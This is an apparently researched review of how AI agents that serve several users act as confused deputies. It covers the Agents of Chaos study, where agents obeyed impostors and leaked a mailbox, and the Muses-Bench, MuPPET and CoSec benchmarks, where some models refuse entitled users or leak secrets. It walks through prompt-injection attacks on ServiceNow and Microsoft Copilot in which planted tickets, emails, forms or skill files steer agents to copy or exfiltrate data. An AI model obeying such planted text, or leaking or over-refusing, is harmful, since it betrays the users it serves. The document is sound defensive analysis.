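This is a good argument about models, but an agent also includes a host program, which can check facts that the model has to infer. In case 8, ordinary code that compared user IDs could have detected the false Chris every time. The impersonation therefore looks like an engineering failure, despite its place in the paper. So does the disclosure of the emails, since the gateway could have refused to open the mailbox for anyone but the owner.

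The rules document is a harder case. In the study, the non-owner told Ash to consult it, so checking the sender could have blocked the harmful actions that followed. But if an innocent question from Chris had led Ash to the same document, the check would have passed, as it would for the finance director and the intern's document, so the paper's argument holds in that situation.

*Agents of Chaos* describes another weakness that access checks would not fully fix, which is that the agents often failed to track who could read what they posted. In case 1, Ash announced that it would reply only by email, then mentioned the secret's existence in a public Discord channel. A host program can look up who belongs to a channel, but judging which facts those people should not learn is harder.

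Agents of Chaos shows how agents behave when the model is practically the only check. Two capable models knew who their owners were and still let other people use the owners' authority. This supports placing the decision outside the model, as ScopeGate does by checking each tool call before it runs. However, the study gave the agents almost unlimited access to tools, so it could not test how much of this a host program would prevent or how well checks like ScopeGate's work.

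### Limits, criticism and follow-up

Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist, for which one example is enough. They did not try to estimate failure rates, and they left some failed attempts out of the paper, so the ratio of eleven cases to five cannot be used to estimate how often attacks succeed. The setting was a private laboratory server where people had been invited to cause trouble, not a company with staff, job roles and an IT department.

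The results cannot be used to rank the two models either. The mailbox disclosures and the successful impersonation all involved agents running Kimi K2.5, but the Claude agents had a different owner, ran on a different server and faced different attacks.

After publication, the authors checked the paper against its logs and collected proposed corrections in Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos — Suggestions*. Besides the correction to case 10, the revised version changes the reported length of a conversation loop between two agents in case 4 from at least nine days to about an hour.

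*The Premise*, a page on an unofficial, unsigned website that is hostile to the study, attributes three complaints about it to two OpenClaw developers, Peter Steinberger and a colleague named only as Vignesh. The first is that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one user and was never meant for a group of hostile strangers. Shapira and colleagues accept this in their revised version, where they write that the set-up ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations and is best seen as "homebrewed". The objection is a strong defence of OpenClaw as a product but a weaker answer to the study's broader point, because companies do put agents in channels that many people share.

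The second complaint is that the study did not compare OpenClaw with similar systems. The paper did not claim that OpenClaw was worse than its rivals, so it did not need this comparison. The third complaint is that the researchers created the vulnerability themselves by connecting the agents to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This complaint does not apply to cases 2, 3 and 8, which took place over email and Discord.

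No other group appears to have repeated the experiment. *ClawSafety* (2026), a benchmark published two months later, describes itself as complementary to *Agents of Chaos*, which found types of failure through open exploration. *ClawSafety* measures how often failures occur under controlled conditions. Muses-Bench also measures how often different models keep users' permissions separate.

### How OpenClaw treats senders

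OpenClaw has strengthened its checks on senders since the study began, but these changes mostly control who may talk to an agent at all. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels reply to a direct message from an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. Agents work only in groups on the operator's *allowlist*, a list of permitted groups or people, and usually respond only when someone mentions them.

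Display names could also let the wrong person match an entry in these lists. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425* (2026) describes a flaw in which two different Discord names could be reduced to the same simplified form. Version 2026.2.22 fixed this by preferring user IDs wherever it could find them. A later change to OpenClaw's code, *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in*, turned off name matching unless the operator enables it.

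NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), published in June 2026 in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports that OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.7 could still accept a changeable Discord display name as proof of identity. Ash made a similar mistake in case 8, but this one was in ordinary code rather than the model's judgement, so moving a check out of the model helps only if the code checks the right thing. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* records a matching flaw for Slack, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.5.3.

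An allowlist would not have prevented most of the study's failures, because the researchers were on the server with the owners' permission. Preventing those failures would have required rules about what each permitted sender could do. OpenClaw has some rules of this kind. According to OSV's *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq*, version 2026.2.19 enforced owner-only tools more consistently. It marked the tools for scheduling tasks, controlling the gateway and logging in to WhatsApp as owner-only, but not the tools for running commands and reading files, which the agents did for non-owners in case 2. Another code change, *Add per-sender group tool policies and fix precedence*, is closer to the rules that would have been required, because it lets operators set different tool policies for different people in a group.

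Allowlists also do not control everything the model reads. By default, OpenClaw passes along quoted messages and thread history mostly as received, so when a permitted person writes to the agent, the model may also read text from someone who cannot give the agent orders.

OpenClaw does not present any of this as a way to separate users who distrust each other. Its guidance originally assumed a single user and now also covers a team whose members trust each other. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use those tools, and sums up most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". It advises operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to assume that the model can be manipulated. It also recommends separate gateways for people who do not trust each other.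 A company whose intern and finance director write in the same channel would have to give up the shared agent to follow that advice.

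## Muses-Bench: tests of whether models keep users' permissions apart

*Agents of Chaos* showed that capable agents can obey the wrong person, but it did not measure how often this happens or which models avoid it best. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested many models on the same set of situations and counted the failures. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, first appeared in April 2026 and now covers 26 models. Its three tasks are guarding a secret, choosing between conflicting instructions and arranging a meeting. Guarding a secret is the closest to the confused deputy problem.

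### Why models expect a single user

Developers train chat models on conversations in which every message has a role. The *system* role is for the developer's instructions, the *user* role is for the person's messages, and the *assistant* role is for the model's replies. When ten people write to an agent in one channel, the host program has to put all their messages in the user role and identify each sender in the text itself, for example with a name before each message. A format could give each person a separate role, but none of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested did so.

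Training also assumes one person to satisfy. The model first learns to reproduce a single good reply *y* to each prompt *x*. Developers then usually collect pairs of replies, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward function *r* that maximises the average of

log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) ),

where *y*⁺ is the preferred reply, *y*⁻ is the other one, and σ turns the difference into a probability. Further training steers the model towards replies with a high reward. Each reply gets one number, so a reply that pleases an intern and exposes the finance director's data has no separate entry for the harm to the director.

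Some developers teach models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users as sources, and the model should follow the higher authority when instructions conflict. This helps when a user contradicts a developer, but not when two colleagues in a channel contradict each other, because both are users. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, point out that a group chat may include administrators, moderators and ordinary members, who all share the user tier. They tested whether models could handle finer ranks by attaching a priority number to each instruction, with up to 12 levels. Even frontier models succeeded in only about 40% of tasks, though missing one instruction meant failing the whole task.

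*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) names "single-user training" as one reason agents reveal one person's data to another. That is plausible, but Yang and colleagues did not test it by training a model with separate user roles. Their best indirect evidence is from the meeting task, where the success rate of each of the four models tested rose by 15 to 32 percentage points when a single organiser spoke for all the participants, with the same calendars and constraints. Models apparently have trouble keeping track of several people even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

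### Guarding a secret

Yang and colleagues describe an agent with several users as choosing the action *a* that maximises

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *U*ᵢ(*a*), where *a* must lie in the permitted set **F**.

*U*ᵢ(*a*) is the value of the action to user *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that user's priority. Access rights determine **F**, not the weights *w*ᵢ, so no benefit to one person can justify showing them another person's data. A model has no such hard limit built in, so the prompt has to supply it.

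The access-control task tests how well models do this. It has 216 scenarios, which work as follows:

1. The prompt gives the model a restricted resource, such as salary data, and a list of the people who may see it. It instructs the model to give those people the full contents and to refuse everyone else.
2. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the users. In a quarter of the scenarios the unauthorised users try no particular trick. In the rest they falsely claim permission, apply pressure or play a role.
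3. The conversation runs for up to ten rounds, and the model answers each user separately.
4. A program searches the answers for *markers*, which are strings from the secret, such as a password.

The *privacy score* is the percentage of unauthorised users who neither received a marker nor got a reply granting them access. The *utility score* is the percentage of authorised users who received the information they asked for. A model that refused everybody would score 100 for privacy and 0 for utility.

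Each disclosure meets Gallo's four conditions, and the only check is the model's judgement. The test is easier than Ash's situation because the names on the messages are correct and the prompt lists who has access. But the secret is in the model's context before anyone asks for it, so a permission check on a database would come too late.

These are the scores of seven of the 26 models:

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
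|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never disclosed information to unauthorised users, but it also did not provide it to about 40% of the users who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 served many more of the entitled users but failed to keep out about 9% of unauthorised ones. Reporting only the privacy score would make GPT-5.6 Sol look better at controlling access, when much of its advantage comes from refusing too often.

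Models with higher privacy scores tended to have lower utility scores, but there were exceptions. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, beat Claude Sonnet 5 on both. Still, all five models with better privacy scores than GLM-5.3 had utility scores below 74, and only GLM-5.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored above 90 on both.

The averages also understate how often a company would see a leak. In a closer analysis of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a final privacy score of 77.8, but it disclosed information to at least one unauthorised person in 36.3% of its conversations.

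### Longer conversations and other people's presence

Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, a decline that single-question tests would have missed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 97 to 82 within five rounds and then stayed there. In one conversation, Haiku refused an unauthorised user access to a vault, then revealed a session ID while repeating that direct access was prohibited. Yang and colleagues conclude that it applied the rule to the vault's interface but not to the information inside.

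The closer analysis also compared the first and last answers in each conversation. Privacy scores fell for four of the five models, two of them only slightly, and GPT-5.2 stayed at 100. Utility scores rose for all five, so part of the privacy decline may come from models becoming more willing to answer anyone rather than losing track of which user is which.

Yang and colleagues reran four models' conversations with the other speakers removed, to test whether single-user training fully explained the models' privacy failures. If it did, the models should have protected secrets better when only one person was talking to them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score did rise, from 78.3 to 89.6, but the other three models' scores fell. GPT-5.2's dropped from 100 to 68.1, while its utility score rose from 60.3 to 99.5. It was the only model with a perfect privacy score in the main test, apparently because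 it became cautious with everyone when several people were present. An attacker would have had a much better chance of getting a secret from it by writing to it alone.

Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *MuPPET* that most models leaked more private information when answering a group than when answering one person. In their benchmark, an assistant speaks for one employee in a group chat and knows private facts about that person, such as a health condition. A colleague then asks an ordinary work question, and a careless answer could reveal those facts. GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 14.2% of cases when only one colleague would read the answer and in 26.7% when the whole group would. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 9.9% and 23.5%.

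Muses-Bench gives each user a private reply, so the model has to consider only one reader at a time, while in *MuPPET* the whole audience reads the same reply, which has to suit every member, as in a shared Slack channel. Muses-Bench therefore probably misses many of the leaks that would occur in such a channel.

### Conflicting instructions and job titles

In the second task, users disagree about what the agent should do. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks the agent to continue it. Each user has an authority level, and the prompt instructs the model to follow the user with the higher level when requests conflict. Programs then check whether the output meets that user's requirements, such as a word limit.

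Nearly every model did worse when requests conflicted. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, and from 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Conflict may not be the whole reason, because the compatible and conflicting requests came from different scenarios. Yang and colleagues checked this by giving four models only the top-ranked user's request from the conflict scenarios. The two weaker models improved, GPT-4o-mini by 5.8 points and Qwen3-30B by 11.0. GPT-5.2 hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 73.6% to 66.5%. For these two models, some of the difficulty seems to come from the instructions themselves rather than the disagreement between users.

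Authority in an office does not always follow rank, since a junior employee may be in charge of a task. To test whether models can handle this, the researchers showed job titles next to the authority levels and gave the highest level to the most junior title. The prompt explained that authority came from owning the task. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B followed the stated levels about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 70.3% to 63.6%, which suggests that it relied partly on an assumption that senior people have more authority. Such a model could let a senior colleague override the person the company had put in charge.

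### Position, role and label

How an instruction reaches a model may also affect whether the model obeys it. A system prompt usually comes first, has its own chat role and is labelled as company policy, so it is hard to tell which of these makes a model obey. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these factors by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and changing only its delivery. They wrote up to five incompatible instructions for each of 1,080 tasks, such as different ways to capitalise a field name, and collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models.

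When two conflicting lines appeared in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one, depending on the model. When the lines appeared in separate messages, that share was only 23% to 63%. The order of posts could therefore matter in a workplace thread, especially if the host program puts the whole thread into a single user message. This is an extrapolation, because Laddha and colleagues compared sources such as the operator, the user and a tool's output, not different coworkers.

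The system role gave less protection than developers might expect. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model followed the policy less than half the time. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank instructions by role, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same labelled text came first in a user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Part of this gap may arise because the chat formats also put tool descriptions in the system or developer message, beside the policy.

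Laddha and colleagues also tried explicit priority numbers. All but the smallest Qwen models followed the numbers more often when they reasoned before answering. The largest model's share of correct choices rose from 76% to 95%. Even with only two priority levels, however, no model followed the higher-priority instruction in 95% of its usable replies, which include replies that followed neither instruction. Models mentioned or hedged about a conflict in fewer than 3% of replies, so a colleague whose instruction was not followed would rarely learn this from the answer.

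### A written policy and an ideal gate

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies for conflicting instructions. One was a written policy in the prompt, with a verified list of users, their roles and their authority levels, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. The other was an ideal gate outside the model, which removed every request except those from the highest-ranked users before the model saw anything. It is ideal because it already knows who should win, which a real system would have to work out. They report results for the gate on two models:

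| Model | Accuracy with written policy | Accuracy with ideal gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7 → 68.0 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9 → 81.4 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 64.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 55.2 |

The policy clearly helped Qwen3-30B and hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the changes for the other two models were small enough to be chance. Because clearer rules may not produce better behaviour, a developer who adds such a policy would have to test it on the particular model.

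The gate improved GPT-4o-mini's accuracy the most. Qwen3-30B's drop may be due to chance, but Yang and colleagues suggest that the gate can also remove context the model needs. Accuracy measures how well the model carried out the winning requests. A company worried about confused deputies would care more about whether a losing request could cause an action, and the gate prevents this by keeping such requests from the model.

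The researchers did not try either remedy on the access-control task, where a similar gate would withhold the secret until an authorised person asked for it.

### Harness-MU

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, did build a remedy for access control. Their system surrounds an existing model with four components:

1. The *Gatekeeper*, which is ordinary code, looks up what each user may see before any model runs.
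2. The *Mediator*, a call to the model, plans how to treat each user. It can recommend sharing the resource or refusing politely and offering other help, and its prompt forbids it to change anyone's permissions.
3. A separate model call, known as a *Worker*, answers each user without seeing the other users' messages.
4. The *ComplianceChecker*, also ordinary code, searches every reply to an unauthorised user for the secret's markers. If it finds one, it replaces the whole reply with a standard refusal.

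Fan and colleagues tested Harness-MU on Muses-Bench with four models. The model that played the users was different from the one in the earlier tests, so the scores below for models without Harness-MU are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Model | Privacy without Harness-MU | Privacy before the final filter | Privacy after the filter | Utility without → with Harness-MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
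| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 | 93.2 | 100 | 59.7 → 98.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 71.5 → 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 93.9 | 100 | 69.7 → 99.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 | 98.9 | 100 | 25.7 → 58.9 |

Planning for each user and answering them separately made the models far more useful to authorised people but barely improved privacy. Nearly all the privacy gain came from the final filter. Fan and colleagues write that Harness-MU "guarantees unbreakable permission boundaries", but the perfect scores are weak evidence for this because the filter and the privacy score search for the same strings. The filter therefore removes exactly what the score would count as a leak.

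String matching misses any reply that conveys the secret in other words. If an employee asks whether a colleague earns more than they do, a truthful "yes" reveals something about the colleague's salary without containing the figure. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti and colleagues had another model judge whether a reply disclosed or strongly implied the private fact. This catches more disclosures, but the judge can make mistakes. Fan and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suggest tracking how sensitive information flows through the system.

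The filter also needs a list of secrets in advance. This is feasible for passwords and account numbers, but much harder for a mailbox like the one Jarvis managed, where nobody had marked the sensitive details. Keeping restricted material away from the Workers that serve unauthorised users would avoid both problems. The disclosures before the final filter suggest that Harness-MU did not do this consistently, since a model is unlikely to repeat a password it has never received.

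With the added components, an average scenario on DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 51 model calls instead of 6 and used five times as many tokens, but it finished 11% sooner because the Workers ran at the same time. Harness-MU only filtered text in these tests. An agent that can send emails or change records also needs checks on its tool calls, such as those in ScopeGate.

### Simulated users and complete agents

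All the people and secrets in Muses-Bench are invented. Paid annotators rated 60 sample cases from the access-control and meeting tasks and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.18 out of 5. The researchers also reran some tests with GPT-4o-mini playing the users. The access-control results seem fairly robust to the choice of simulator, since privacy scores moved by no more than about five points and the ranking of models stayed the same, but success in arranging meetings fell by as much as 28 points. Neither check covers the behavior of real colleagues, who may know each other's habits and have informal permission that no list records.

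Muses-Bench also tests models through a chat interface, without the files, tools and lasting memory of a workplace agent. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested complete agent systems, including OpenClaw, in 208 simulated situations with several users and groups. It counted a disclosure if protected information reached an unauthorised person or group, even when the model had paraphrased it. OpenClaw completed 96% of the legitimate tasks with either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Qwen 3.8 Max, but it disclosed protected information in 29% of all trials with Gemini and 47% with Qwen.

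In 96 of the situations, someone's membership or role changed, or groups merged, split or altered their relationship, before the agent had to act. Some agents kept using permissions that the change had ended. Beede had reported a similar failure with GitHub access in a production agent.

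## ServiceNow and Microsoft 365 Copilot: agents that run with a user's own permissions

The agents in Muses-Bench and *CoSec* held information that some of the people writing to them had no right to see. One remedy is to give an agent only the rights of the person using it. ServiceNow's AI agents work this way by default, and so does Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Such an agent can still be a confused deputy, even though it has no rights that its user lacks.

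The conclusion is right for open requests, but an agent may also act on text that somebody else wrote, as with the finance director's agent and the intern's document. Since 2025, security researchers have shown in both ServiceNow and Microsoft products that such text can control how the agent uses the reader's permissions.

### A support ticket in ServiceNow

The AI agents in ServiceNow's Now Assist product work on records such as IT support tickets. In November 2025, Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, which sells security tools for business software, reported that a user with few permissions could steer an administrator's agent by leaving text in a ticket.

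In Costello's test, only the administrator could use the agents. One agent read and categorised tickets, and another could read, create and update many kinds of record. A separate low-rights account could create tickets but could not read other people's. Costello used this account to create a ticket with instructions in its description. When the administrator had an agent process that ticket, the agents fetched the contents of another ticket, which the low-rights user could not open, and copied them into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them.

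ServiceNow's access lists worked correctly. They blocked the low-rights user from the other ticket and let the administrator's agent open it, because the administrator had the right to read it. In Gallo's notation, the low-rights user is *U*, the agent is *D*, and the right is permission to read the other ticket. The administrator was also allowed to edit the ticket that received the copy. Checking the administrator's rights for each action separately would not have prevented the harm, because it came from combining a permitted read with a permitted write.

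The agent that categorised tickets did not need to be powerful for this to work, because Now Assist lets agents find and recruit one another through a feature called agent discovery. When an agent cannot complete a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator looks for a suitable agent on the same team. By default, all agents that a company publishes to the same chat interface join one team and can discover each other, often without administrators realising it. Limiting each agent to a few tools therefore gives little protection if an agent that reads untrusted text can pass work to one that edits records.

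Costello also got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where email was available, to send the contents of records outside the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation. This position has some merit, because customers already had settings that would have prevented the attack. Costello says such attacks succeed only when tools run without supervision, and recommends requiring a person's approval for tools that edit records or send emails, and splitting agents into small teams. However, ServiceNow's defaults put the agents on one team and made them discoverable, and a company has to know about these defaults before it can change them.

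AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem, since on 19 November 2025 it announced a product that blocks prompt injection against Now Assist agents (AppOmni, 2025). But in its reply, ServiceNow disputed whether the behaviour was a fault, not whether it occurred.

Supervision would at least require approval from the right person, the administrator whose rights the agent is about to use. Ash and the Slack app that merged code had both accepted confirmation from the attacker. Supervision helps only if the administrator sees what the agent is about to copy, and where, and notices that the copying has nothing to do with the task. Someone who approves dozens of record updates a day could easily miss that.

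### BodySnatcher

Costello found another fault in ServiceNow that autumn, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher. This time the platform was wrong about who was asking.

ServiceNow lets people talk to its chatbot from other services, such as Slack, and must match each person there to a ServiceNow account. Some new connections for AI agents authenticated the outside service with the same secret for every ServiceNow customer, then accepted an email address alone as proof of the person's identity. An outsider who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator without a password or any second check. Costello used the flaw to run an agent as an administrator and create a new account with full administrative rights.

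Gallo's four lines also apply to BodySnatcher, but the remedy is different. Correctly identifying the sender would have stopped BodySnatcher, as it would have stopped the researcher who impersonated Ash's owner. It would not have stopped the attack through the ticket, because ServiceNow had already identified the administrator as the person who started the agent and the low-rights user as the person who wrote the description.

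The agent made the impersonation far more damaging. Costello judged the identity flaw alone a fairly small risk. An attacker could send messages in someone else's name, perhaps to trick support staff, but could not see the replies. ServiceNow's older chatbot could only follow workflows a developer had laid out in advance. But the company also shipped an example agent that could create records in any table, including those for users and their roles.

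ServiceNow treated BodySnatcher as a vulnerability. Costello reported it on 23 October 2025, and a week later the company fixed it on most of the systems it hosts. It also removed the example agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. It quoted ServiceNow's advisory, which warned that an outsider could "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform". MITRE's public catalogue of software vulnerabilities has listed the flaw as *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) since 12 January 2026. The ticket attack can have much the same result, giving an ordinary user the administrator role, but ServiceNow left customers to prevent it.

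### EchoLeak and later attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it searches the emails, files and chats that the employee can access and gives the relevant ones to the model. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone who knows an employee's email address can send a message to a mailbox that it searches.

EchoLeak, made public in June 2025, exploited this. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how Aim Labs, which found it, used an outsider's email to extract an employee's data. The employee did not have to open the email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant, Copilot retrieved it along with confidential material and followed the outsider's instructions. Copilot's answer made the employee's browser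 request an image, and that request sent the confidential data to the outsider's server.

PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI had a similar structure, but it needed a member of the same workspace to plant the text and the victim to click a link, neither of which EchoLeak required.

Microsoft had several defences. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and the web page limited the sites from which a browser could load images. Planted instructions are hard to detect because ordinary business email is full of instructions. The limit on images failed because one of the permitted sites was a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on anyone's request. The browser could reach the attacker's server through this service, which made the service a confused deputy in Hardy's sense too, although it involved no language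 model.

Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text causes a model to use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that reaches protected resources through a "suid binary", a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. The attack resembles Hardy's compiler case, except that Hardy's customer started the compiler and the outsider had to wait for an employee to use Copilot.

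Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and told Aim Labs that the vulnerability had not affected any customers. A later case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), describes it as critical and reports that analyses published that June found no exploitation outside the research. To Ravia's knowledge, no setting could have protected a company before the fix, so customers had less control over Copilot than over Now Assist.

In 2026 the security firm Varonis described another attack, SearchLeak, in which one click on a link let an attacker take material from the victim's mailbox, calendar and files. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it, according to an article on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the attack could expose anything the victim was allowed to see, because Copilot operates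 with the victim's permissions. The link carried the attacker's text into Copilot as a prompt, so a defence that treated emails as untrusted but the user's own messages as trusted could have missed it.

The laboratory that found EchoLeak, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, published three more attacks that need no click on 3 December 2026 in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). In each, an outsider's email stayed in the inbox until an ordinary request led Copilot to retrieve it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Copilot's sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs code, did not block outgoing traffic, although it was documented to do so. Microsoft fixed the three attacks between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew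 of no case where anyone had used them.

EchoLeak and ReLeak both depended on Copilot reading outside email while it had access to confidential material. Microsoft's fixes evidently did not change this, and changing it would be hard because people use Copilot largely to deal with their email.

### Copilot Studio and Copilot Cowork

An attacker could use a form, rather than an email, to plant text for agents that companies build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes this flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and internal websites. Text entered in a SharePoint form could trigger the agent's connected actions and send customer data to the attacker's email address. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and confirms that the attacker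 did not need to log in. Microsoft has patched it. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, fixed a similar flaw in which text in a public form led an agent to email out sales contacts.

The way a builder connects a Copilot Studio agent determines whose permissions it uses. If a form submission starts the agent, it may have no signed-in employee whose permissions it can use, so it probably relies on the builder's login or a service account. In that case, the flaw is more like the over-privileged service accounts in Beede's test than like EchoLeak.

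Microsoft's fix for an earlier attack on Copilot Studio may have been narrow. The security firm Zenity described the attack, which leaked data without a click from the user, in a 2025 article on the Cloud Security Alliance website. Microsoft rated it critical and issued a fix within two months, but Zenity's own tests suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier that recognised the text Zenity had reported.

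Copilot Cowork is a newer Microsoft agent that carries out longer tasks with the user's permissions. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how the agent could leak documents despite its built-in request for approval. The planted text was in a *skill*, an instruction file that a user uploads to teach the agent a task. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent collected links to the user's files and put them in a Teams message addressed to the user. Opening the message sent the links to an outside server.

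According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams, but PromptArmor found that it did not ask when the recipient was the user. A message to the user can still leak data to someone else if opening it contacts another server, even though the user can already read everything the agent might include. Cowork's record of its actions did not show the harmful part of the message, so the user could not have spotted the problem there.

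The leaked links also bypassed the files' permission checks, so anyone with a link could download the file without signing in. This makes the links a kind of capability, which protects a resource only as long as the program holding it does not give it to the wrong party.

A user who uploads a skill for writing weekly reviews to Cowork has not agreed to publish company files, and only 5 of the skill file's 81 lines were hostile. Cowork still has a partial defense, because the user chose to upload the skill and an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. Slack and Microsoft made much the same argument in 2022, when they replied that Chen and colleagues' attacker first had to trick someone into installing an app. PromptArmor adds that planted text could also reach the agent from web pages or connected tools.

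PromptArmor presented the leak as a risk in the product's design, not as a specific bug. It advised companies to remove permissions their staff do not need and to consider blocking downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites. Blocking downloads also prevents people from opening the files in Word or Excel. PromptArmor's report includes no response from Microsoft. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a separate flaw that let an attacker run commands in the agent's sandbox and extract any data the agent could reach. That flaw appears to be fixed, since PromptArmor writes about it in the past tense.

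### Why the permission checks passed

The cases fail at different points once they are broken down by author and check:

| Case | Author of the instruction | Question the checks answered correctly | Question they missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now Assist ticket | Employee with few rights | May the administrator read one ticket and edit the other? | Did the administrator want this copy? |
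| BodySnatcher | Outsider | May an administrator create accounts? | Is this the administrator? |
| EchoLeak | Outsider | May the employee read this material? | May the email's author choose where it goes? |
| Copilot Cowork | Author of the skill | May the user read these files and receive this message? | May the skill's author have the files? |

When an agent runs with the rights of its user *R*, the connected system tests only whether

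(*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*R*).

If text by another author *A* prompted the action, nothing has checked whether (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*A*). An agent limited to its user's rights is therefore safe from confusion only when all its instructions come from that user.

An author's potential gain depends on the rights that *R* has and *A* lacks. A colleague with the same access as the reader gains little, except perhaps the chance to make the reader appear responsible. The gap is much wider when an administrator's agent reads an ordinary employee's ticket, and widest when the author is a stranger with no rights. Senior staff and administrators are the most valuable targets because their agents can do the most. For the same reason, PromptArmor advises companies to reduce their employees' permissions, although a finance director will always need some rights that a stranger should not have.

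### The comparison with database injection

Software developers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. A badly written website inserts whatever a visitor types straight into a SQL command, so a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. Developers can prevent this with *parameterised queries*, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

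In December 2025, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, argued that no such repair may ever exist for language models. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, makes the argument in roughly these steps:

1. A parameterised query works because a database engine handles commands and data differently.
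2. A language model has no such distinction, because it processes all text as one sequence of tokens.
3. Developers can train a model to favour certain instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks. These methods add a distinction that the model does not itself enforce, so they can make an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out.
4. Companies should therefore expect some attacks to succeed, and design their systems to limit the harm.

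The second step is Shapira and colleagues' argument about tokens. David C draws from it the more practical conclusion that security teams should view the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, as they did at Tymshare by giving the compiler a way to specify which authority it was using. But a model cannot reliably choose which authority to use if it cannot reliably tell whose instruction it is following.

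Some agents built on language models are still safer than others, because software around the model can block an action. David C recommends such safeguards and suggests judging a system by the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools. By that standard, the Now Assist set-up gave anyone who could file a ticket an administrator's power to edit records. David C suggests that if an organisation cannot tolerate the risk that remains after adding safeguards, it may be better not to use a language model for the task.

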